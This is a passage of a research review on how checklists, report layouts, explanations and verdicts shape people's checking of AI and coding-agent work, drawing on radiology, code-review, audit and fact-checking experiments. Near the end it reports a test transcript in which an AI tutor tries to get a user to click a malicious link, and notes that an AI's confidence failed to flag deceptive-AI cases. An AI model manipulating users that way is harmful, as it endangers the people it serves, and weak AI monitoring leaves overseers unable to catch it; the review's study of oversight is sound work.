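Measuring this directly in a clinic is difficult, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains. A radiologist who misses a cancer doesn't know it, and neither do the researchers unless the cancer appears on a later scan or causes symptoms. Collecting the data for one trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) took more than seven years. Records of real pull requests have the same problem, because they contain only the bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

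*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The researchers already knew the correct readings, so they could count every miss. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, so the task resembled checking a pre-filled form. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

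| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm, because the correct suggestions probably helped. For example, a radiologist who would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions might score 80% with correct suggestions and 40% with wrong ones. The wrong suggestions would then account for only 20 points of the 40-point gap.

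The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists more trusting, but every participant saw them, so the study has no comparison group to show their effect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who started with three correct values did no worse afterward than people who started with three wrong ones, but three may be too few to build trust. Rating a mammogram also requires more judgment than finding a number in a table, and a radiologist who is unsure has more reason to defer to the machine.

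## Experiments on checklists, prompts and the order of material

An agent's report combines a structure, such as an ordered list of headings, with answers the agent wrote. Researchers have also studied structure without answers, by giving people an instruction, a blank checklist or rearranged material and leaving them to find the errors themselves. The software studies mostly involve code written by people, and some of the most relevant experiments are not about software.

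### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line change that let people register for a website. The change had two security flaws. After a database error, the program copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can now break quickly.

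The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group received ordinary review instructions, and a second also read that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two groups read the same instructions as the second and had to work through a blank checklist, answering each question with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The general checklist had 22 questions, some of which did not apply to the change. The tailored one had seven, all relevant, and both checklists covered the two flaws.

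| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same request, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same request, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The last figure comes from the study's count of 28 out of 41, although the study itself prints 61%.

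Asking developers to look for security problems raised the detection rate, averaged over both flaws, from 12% to 54%, which is about four and a half times as high. Adding a checklist made little or no difference. Braz and colleagues describe developers who received the request as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Many developers in the ordinary-review group apparently hadn't been thinking about security. When the researchers asked why they had missed the password in the log, they most often said they had concentrated on other things, such as the code's readability. The one person who found it worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

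Of the 76 developers who had a checklist, 32 said it was useful, and several went back to the logging code after reading the question about it. But others had already spotted the flaws, and a few ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. A question about encryption is also little help to a reviewer who believes that MD5 is safe, and lack of knowledge was the main reason developers with a checklist gave for missing the MD5 flaw.

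The study is weaker evidence against checklists than it may seem from the nearly equal percentages. The margin of error for each comparison with the request alone is more than 20 percentage points in either direction. No group had a checklist without the request, so the study can't rule out that a checklist alone works as well as the request alone.

The study also couldn't measure whether people looking for security flaws overlooked ordinary bugs, because the researchers tried to remove every other problem from the code. They didn't report false alarms either. Asking reviewers to look for security problems probably wouldn't help them find the refund bug in the discount code example, and might leave them less time to look for it. A broader request, such as "check everything that uses a value this change affects", could lead them to the refunds even if nobody had thought of refunds beforehand,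 but it would take much longer to carry out.

### Checklists and unguided reading

Earlier comparisons of checklists with unguided reading gave mixed results. In an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo that Braz and colleagues cite, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Other researchers found no difference between the two methods when people inspected requirements documents, which describe what a program should do.

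Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, gave 20 computer science students a 156-line program with 18 seeded errors. Ten of the students had a checklist. The researchers combined each group into four imaginary teams, compared the team averages, and concluded that the two methods were equally effective. With only four numbers on each side, even a large difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

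Individually, however, students without a checklist found 46% of the errors on average, while those with one found 33%. A standard test on the 20 scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

The students with a checklist may have found fewer errors because they stopped sooner, after 42 minutes on average compared with 59 for the others. Both groups found roughly one error every seven minutes. Perhaps answering the last question on the list made the students feel they had finished. A report could shorten a review in the same way, which was the most harmful case in the model of limited checking time. But these were 20 beginners inspecting code for the first time, and the experiment did not test why they stopped.

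Akinola and Osofisan also point out that people usually write checklist questions about kinds of defect they have seen before, so an inspector who follows the list may miss whole classes of new ones. The fixed fields of a report have the same limitation. Checklist questions can also be too vague. For example, "Is the inspected artifact correct?" gives the inspector no guidance on how to find out.

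*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022) compared unguided review, a checklist and a "guided checklist" that also told reviewers how to go through the code. Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves, one of the researchers, told Horizons in *Checklists make for better software* that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. But Horizons reports that on complex changes, people did better with a simple checklist that let them find their own way through the code. The participants had little experience of code review, and experts might need less help or a different kind.

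### One comment from an earlier reviewer

An existing review comment is a more specific prompt than a checklist question because it points to an actual mistake. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether such a comment makes reviewers overlook other kinds of bug. The researchers gave each of 85 developers one of two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one bug of another. Roughly half the developers saw a comment that appeared to come from an earlier reviewer and identified one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the remaining two bugs.

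One change had a comment about a missing check for null, a value that means "nothing here" and can crash a program, and the other had a comment about an unusual input, or corner case, that the code handled wrongly.

| Comment about | Remaining bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing null check | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
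| Corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment's only clear effect was helpful. It reminded developers to check for null values passed in from elsewhere, which they rarely do because they expect the other code to have checked. They already look for corner cases, so a reminder about those made less difference.

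Developers who saw a comment found the different type of bug somewhat less often in both changes, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across the two changes, 63% found it with a comment and 71% without one. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the comment could have done no harm or a lot of harm. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger study would have found only a trivial effect. That seems too confident, because the null-check experiment showed a 16-point drop, which would matter if it were real.

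Still, the result seems to differ from that of the experiment with GPT-4's complete draft reviews, where developers added few of the seeded issues that the draft had missed. The difference may come partly from the measurements, because only Spadini and colleagues compared how often people with and without the prompt found the same bug, which the prompt didn't mention.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference. A reviewer who sees one comment still has nearly all the work to do, and participants in this experiment were asked to find as many bugs as possible. A reviewer who receives a complete draft already has something to submit. One comment also takes little time to read and check, while a dozen could take up much of the review.

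The comment may also affect trust. It shows that the code contains at least one mistake, which gives the reviewer a reason to expect more. An agent's report that lists passing tests and no known risks instead suggests that the code is correct. If trust explains the effect, the closest equivalent in a report would be an admission, such as "I did not check what happens when the discount code is empty". That might prompt the reviewer to try other missing values too, but the experiment did not test comments by the code's own author.

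The file-order experiment in *First Come First Served* provides some evidence against the worry that a reviewer reading a report might feel finished after finding the first bug and stop, at least for ordinary code review. The code had two unrelated bugs. Among the developers who found one of them, 50% also found the other, compared with 44% of those who missed it. However, skilled reviewers are more likely to find both, which could hide a tendency to stop early.

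### Which file comes first

Most code review tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, 106 developers reviewed a change to five short files, with one seeded bug in the first file and another in the last. The researchers randomly decided which bug came first. One bug gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although the code's documentation specified 10%. The other, a missing "break" command, added a second shipping charge to orders from the UK.

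| Bug | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong membership discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. The result for the shipping bug is compatible with no effect or with an effect as large as that for the discount bug. Overall, developers found 57% of the bugs in first place and 40% of those in last place.

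They also had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last one for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters said that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. In Spadini and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the comment had no clear effect on detection, but half of the developers who found the second corner-case bug after seeing it said the comment had influenced them extremely. Reviewers' own impressions are therefore weak evidence of whether a report has steered them.

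The same researchers found a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from real projects. Later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the changes and whether a file contained tests. But comments are only a rough sign of attention, because a reviewer who reads a correct file carefully may have nothing to say.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for effects of file order on software quality in 330,343 pull requests. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it also fixed a bug in it. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th.

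This is very weak evidence that order causes missed bugs. The correlation between position and later fixes was only 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a file in 30th place, and such large changes may differ from small ones in many other ways. The measure of missed bugs is also loose. It labels more than half of all files as having had one, and it doesn't distinguish bugs present at the earlier review from bugs introduced later.

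Developers are unsure whether the order matters. In a survey of 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, only 10% considered alphabetical order optimal. The study reports that 64% were concerned or uncertain about its effect on finding bugs, but most of these answered "maybe". Only about 8% said the order had ever affected their ability to find a bug. More than half said they usually review files in another order, such as most important first, so the default order may have less influence at work than in an experiment.

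Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested different orders of code changes with 50 participants. Spadini and colleagues summarize the results as showing no substantial evidence that order affected how well people reviewed. Spadini and other colleagues also tested what happens when reviewers read the tests before the main code. The reviewers found more bugs in the tests and as many in the main code, but noticed fewer places where the main code would be hard to maintain.

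These results suggest that an agent's report should put the fields most likely to reveal a problem near the top. In the discount code example, "Assumptions" and "Known risks" come last, after a summary and a test result that make the change look finished. Moving them up takes no extra work, but the benefit may be small because a reviewer can read five short fields in a minute, whereas the reading in the file experiment was long enough for attention to fade.

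A report could have a larger effect on the order in which people read the code. The refund bug is in the checkout file, which comes first alphabetically. If the report begins with "All 14 discount tests pass", the reviewer may start with the tests and reach the checkout file last. A team could counter this by asking two reviewers to start with different files, so that no file comes last for both. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

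### Branches missing from a fault tree

Code review experiments rarely test how people interpret a missing heading. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (1978), in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a full tree, and others saw one of two versions, each missing three branches. Causes without their own branch belonged under "all other problems".

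| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree A | Shortened tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| "All other problems" if people had fully allowed for the missing branches | – | 47% | 61% |

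People who saw the full tree assigned 39% of failures to the branches that tree A lacked. The share that people who saw tree A assigned to "all other problems" should therefore have been 39 points higher, but it was only 6 points higher. For tree B, it should have been 53 points higher but was 15 points higher. Participants spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see.

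Asking people to think about how complete the tree was helped only partly. Experienced car mechanics also failed to allow for the missing branches, so students' limited knowledge of cars doesn't fully explain the problem. People also judged a branch more important when it was split into two. An agent's report with separate fields for "unit tests", "integration tests" and "manual tests" might similarly make testing seem like a larger part of the risk than it is.

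Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein explained the result by saying that people overlook causes the fault tree leaves out. Hirt and Castellan offered another explanation in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988). If the tree has no branch for the ignition system, a person may still think of a bad spark plug and reasonably put it under "other engine problems". This could account for part of the shift, but it is a less plausible explanation for causes such as vandalism, which do not clearly belong under another branch such as the fuel system.

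The experiment measured estimates, and participants did not have to find a fault in a real car. Estimates still matter in the model of limited checking time, because the best way to divide a review depends on the share of errors outside the report, which the reviewer has to estimate. If reviewers underestimate that share as badly as people did with the shortened fault trees, they will spend too much time on what the report covers, even if they divide their time sensibly given what they believe. A heading such as "Other" may not correct this, since the fault trees had one too.

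### Questionnaires about fraud

Auditors have long used lists of "red flags", or warning signs that a company's managers may be committing fraud. Pincus tested one in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989). Each of 137 auditors judged the risk of fraud in either a case where managers had committed it or a case where they had not. Some used the questionnaire and others did not.

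Auditors who used the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs than those who didn't. Their risk judgments were about as good as the other auditors' in the case without fraud, but worse in the case with fraud, where they rated the risk lower.

One possible explanation is that a long list dilutes the important signs. Even a fraudulent company will look normal on most questions, and an auditor who has just written "no" thirty times may give too little weight to three worrying answers. An auditor without a checklist who notices the same three signs has fewer reassuring findings to weigh against them. A report with many fields could affect a code reviewer in the same way, because the general impression is still good when eleven fields look fine and one mentions an odd assumption.

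Later studies partly supported Pincus. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (2004), Asare and Wright also found that auditors assessing a case based on a real fraud rated the risk of fraud lower with a standard checklist than without one. But in *Reliance on Decision Aids* (1997), Eining, Jones and Loebbecke found that auditors were better at distinguishing high-risk cases from low-risk ones when they used an expert system, a program that helped them combine the warning signs. This suggests that people need help weighing the answers as well as collecting them.

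Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) defended checklists in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*. They pointed to successful uses in other fields and argued that audit research had paid too little attention to how people design checklists and fit them to the task. This is a fair objection to judging all checklists by one questionnaire. The concern about agents' reports remains, though, because many projects will use a standard template for every change.

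### Surgical checklists

The best-known success comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared patients before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed.

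A much larger study found little effect. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed. Ontario's hospitals had less room for improvement, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without completing the steps.

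Neither study offers much evidence about finding hidden errors. Most items on a surgical checklist remind the team to do something they already know how to do, such as confirming the patient's identity or giving antibiotics on time. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%. Carrying out these steps more often could plausibly save lives, but it is different from examining finished work for errors. Counting the sponges comes closest to a search, since a missing one may still be inside the patient, but the team knows exactly what it is looking for.

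### When the agent fills in the answers

The fault-tree result probably also applies to a form that an agent has filled in, because it depends on which headings people see, not on who wrote the text under them. The problem could be even worse with an agent, because it is most likely to leave out what it failed to notice, and its mistakes are likely to be there too. The researchers, by contrast, removed branches without regard to where a particular car's fault lay.

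The effect of file order should carry over too, since the reviewer still has to read the code. It is less clear whether the security request would work as well above a completed form. The developers in Braz and colleagues' study read the request and then saw the code, with nothing to suggest that it was secure. A form entry such as "Security: no problems found" also reminds reviewers about security, but gives them a reason not to check for problems themselves.

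For the same reason, checklists that an agent has filled in may not help reviewers the way blank ones helped some developers. Those developers went back to the logging code because a question about it was still unanswered. An agent's answer, such as "No sensitive data in the logs", might have seemed to settle the question, much as the green ticks in the web-agent experiment may have reassured people.

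The surgical results suggest that a template could also improve the agent's work before anyone reviews it. An agent that has to fill in "Tests run" may be more likely to run the tests, much as a surgical team with a checklist is more likely to give the antibiotics. Someone on the project would still need to check the log to confirm that the tests ran. Even if the template prevented many errors, it might not help the reviewer find the rest.

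A team could keep the benefit of an open question by having reviewers fill in a short blank checklist before they see the agent's answers. US rules for computer-aided mammography require a similar order. Reviewers could then look again wherever their answers differ from the agent's. This comparison would not help with questions missing from the checklist, however, and busy reviewers might read the agent's answers first to save time.

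## Experiments on showing explanations, verdicts or only evidence

An agent's report can combine a verdict, such as "All 14 discount tests pass", with the agent's reasons, its stated confidence, and evidence such as the raw test output. Researchers have tested these elements separately, mostly by asking people to judge one AI answer at a time.

### Explanations and the effort of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people rely on AI more sensibly when it explains itself, as many researchers had expected. In earlier experiments that seemed to support this, Bansal and colleagues noticed, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. They instead used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers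 and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve results significantly more than confidence scores did. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its answers either way. In a pilot study, this effect was weaker when the AI also highlighted words that pointed to the opposite answer. Bansal and colleagues describe a review with a positive first sentence and a negative ending. If the AI highlights only the first sentence, a reader can easily stop there.

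In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, where they helped more when they were easier to follow. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. This fits the model of limited checking time, in which a worker weighs the effort of a check against the consequences of a mistake.

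Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Anyone can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit, but a list of the factors behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The combination also did better in three others, but there the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce that result without an explanation. The remaining 21 showed no such advantage. Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already known, so the pattern is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

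### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

The most detailed comparison is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were factually accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled all 1,918 sentences.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

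The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People working without help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers therefore sent these 280 sentences to people and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, though that figure may be slightly too high because they chose the cutoff using the same sentences.

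Routing work by confidence also limits which mistakes people can catch. The study's figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, which nobody would review under this system.

In the next experiment, the researchers divided people into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The last group saw two full outputs, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

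| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the study's other figures. Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Search results without the quotes had almost no effect, so the AI's selection of quotes seems to have helped.

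People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the same quotes did far worse when the AI was wrong, with or without a confidence score. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had no statistically significant effect, but that is only weak evidence that verdicts alone are harmless.

The two opposing outputs did not significantly help or hurt. They contained twice as much text as any other version, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them.

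If the rates in the table stayed the same, evidence alone would give higher accuracy than the full output only when the AI was wrong in more than about 26% of cases. The AI was wrong in about 40% of these 280 sentences. With a more reliable AI, the full output could give higher average accuracy while still making people miss more of the AI's mistakes.

The quotes may also have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong. The study classified cases by the AI's final verdict and did not assess the evidence separately. An agent that selects misleading evidence could do more harm than this fact-checker did.

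Every version of the help made people slower. Search results alone slowed them the most but did not improve accuracy, so extra time by itself doesn't explain the benefit of the quotes.

### Practice and bonuses

The benefit of evidence disappeared in a later round, when the pool of participants had more experience. On the low-confidence sentences, people without help were now right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with confidence scores reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Experienced participants may have found the same evidence themselves. However, experience was not randomly assigned, and weaker participants may have dropped out between rounds.

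Practice may also explain much of the two-point gain in accuracy that was one of the study's main results. Combining the AI with people who saw evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the unassisted judgments came from the first round, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In the last round, when both groups could include experienced people, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%.

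In another test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. Unlike the higher rewards in the maze study, the bonus did not reduce overreliance. People who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on sentences the AI got wrong than people working without help. More effort could improve accuracy on those sentences, since the bonus raised it from about 61% to 67% among people without help. Perhaps those who saw a verdict and a plausible argument didn't think they needed to try harder. The target may also have seemed out of reach.

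### Whole documents, passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared evidence and explanations in a task closer to checking a form. For each of three news articles on endangered animals, an AI had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. The researchers planted errors so that, on average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. Each of the 162 participants could consult one kind of support: the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, or an AI's explanation of the answer.

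| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The first two rows are estimates from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. The study itself found that people shown AI explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers.

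Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with explanations also rejected fewer correct answers. A rough signal detection calculation from the averages gives sensitivities of 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation. The criterion, where a higher value means more willingness to accept answers, was 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively. People who read an explanation were therefore much more willing to accept answers, but only slightly worse at telling right from wrong.

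Their confidence did not reflect this, just as confidence did not distinguish right judgments from wrong ones when people checked a web agent's work with a list of requirements. People who saw explanations also placed more trust in the AI that had filled in the form, but they did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than other people rated the article or paragraphs.

The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers asked a model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against those. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. Participants in this group also had no access to the article. A model asked to look for errors would probably have misled fewer people. An agent's report resembles the explanation in that the agent is presenting its own work, but a code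 reviewer can open the diff.

For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of support. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They also seemed to do better than people with three paragraphs, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues suggest that short extracts can leave out information needed to judge a longer answer. For example, if a summary of threats to a bird omits one, three paragraphs may not reveal the omission.

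### Showing two possible answers

An AI can also show its second choice, which might discourage people from settling on the first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about science, logic, long texts and deceptive AI behavior. GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The main comparison covered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

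| | Without AI help | With the AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Human accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

In this table, "the AI was right" means that its most common answer over 20 attempts was correct. The 17-point gain in the first row is statistically significant, but the five-point gain in the second is not (95% confidence interval from about −2 to +13 points).

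Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance. When the AI was wrong, 61% of responses still followed one of its suggestions, and only 22% of those were correct. But people did at least as well on these questions with the suggestions as without them. Jain and colleagues count help as causing overreliance only if it makes people less accurate on questions the AI gets wrong, and by that measure Xu's study found none. A drop in accuracy would have been hard to detect, because people without help got fewer than one in five of these questions right.

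The researchers also looked at individual questions. Suggestions seemed most useful when they made checking easier, for example by giving readers of a long text something specific to look for. On some tedious questions, people seemed to take a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. People also sometimes passed over the second suggestion when it was correct, so listing an alternative does not ensure people consider it.

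Routing questions between people and the AI was less successful here than in the fact-checking study. Across 952 questions, the best routing method reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People rarely answered correctly when the AI was wrong, and the AI's confidence did little to identify the cases where they did. On the questions about deceptive AI behavior, its confidence was essentially useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A team that sends only an agent's low-confidence work to human reviewers could have the same problem.

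### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can change when people see the AI's output instead of what it shows. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements, with reasons. In a quarter of the cases, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another.

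Some people saw the AI's advice immediately. To make the others think first, the researchers had each of them choose an ingredient before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

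The 8% is striking because the AI's mistake was partly an omission. The missing ingredient was visible in the photograph and listed among the possible answers, much as the moved line in the discount code example is visible in the diff. Nearly half of the people without AI picked it, but hardly anyone did with the AI's advice on the screen. This is some of the strongest evidence for the anchoring hypothesis, but the AI also recommended the wrong ingredient, so the result reflects both the omission and the bad advice. The participants were also online workers doing a short task for $2.50.

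Making people think first helped them when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse in those cases than people who had no advice. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they were apparently a little less likely to follow the AI when it was right. They also found these versions more complex to use. When the researchers also scored the choice of replacement, the improvement on the AI's mistakes was significant only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

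The three methods did not differ significantly, so the study supports making people stop and think but does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. It therefore only partly supports having code reviewers fill in a blank checklist before they read an agent's report.

### Do the findings conflict?

The first two sets of findings can be reconciled by looking at how much effort the explanations save. Highlighted words in a short review save little, since a careful reader still has to read the rest, while a path through a difficult maze saves a lot. Vasconcelos and colleagues also reproduced the lack of benefit in their easy mazes, where people could find the way almost as quickly themselves.

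The DeepMind study is a harder test of the verifiability argument. The full output contained everything people needed to check the AI's verdict, including the quotes that had helped another group. If being able to verify an answer were enough, the two groups should have done about equally well on the AI's mistakes, but they did not. One possible explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Quotes make checking easier, but a verdict gives people an answer they can accept without checking. Fok and Weld describe how explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, so their argument is best read as a claim that verifiability is necessary for an explanation to help, but not sufficient.

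The results for showing two answers are less settled. In the beer reviews, marking words on both sides made people less inclined to follow the AI's answer. In the DeepMind study, showing two opposing arguments avoided overreliance but didn't help when the AI was right. Showing the top two answers in the later study did help when the AI was right. The length of the text and the difficulty of the questions could explain the difference, but no experiment has varied them while keeping everything else the same.

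These findings favor showing the raw test results in an agent's report, either above the sentence "All 14 discount tests pass" or in place of it. A reviewer who saw "13 passed, 1 skipped" could notice the first bug in the discount code example without having to doubt the agent. This might not help an experienced developer who always opens the test results anyway.

### From one answer to a whole piece of work

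In nearly all of these experiments, participants did not have to choose what to judge. The DeepMind participants knew which sentence might be wrong, and each meal had about ten possible answers. The studies therefore provide little information on whether evidence helps people find a mistake that no claim mentions.

Fok and Weld's maze example shows why the difference matters. A drawn path can prove that an exit is reachable. If the path crosses a wall, that explanation fails, but another route might still exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid path to one isn't enough, because another exit might have a shorter path. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, but they did not test this.

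The claim "The shop refuses expired codes" is closer to the question about one exit, because a single expired code that works would disprove it. "This change is safe to merge" is closer to the question about three exits, but nobody has listed what the reviewer would need to check.

Xu and colleagues tested another method that shows the danger of letting an AI choose the questions. GPT-5-mini divided each problem into smaller tasks, answered them, and asked people for help where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The method worked well for some factual questions that required several separate searches.

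In 17 transcripts, people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The system got all 17 wrong, while a majority of people working without it got nine right. The model produced the final answers, so this didn't directly test what people would notice. But the method went wrong in how it divided the work into smaller tasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The system divided the job of judging this conversation into ten tasks about gardening, including weeds, ground-cover plants and ways to keep cats away, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

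## How reviewers treat agents' pull requests in practice

Most of the experiments so far involved small groups and tasks that researchers had set up. Real projects provide far more data, but they usually record only whether maintainers merged a change, how long that took and what people wrote in the comments, which doesn't show how many errors reviewers found. In the first section's invented comparison of 100 changes reviewed with and without a report, the report would raise the merge rate from 66% to 82%. A team that tracked only merges would see this as an improvement, even though the number of faulty changes merged would also rise from six to ten.

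### Description style and speed

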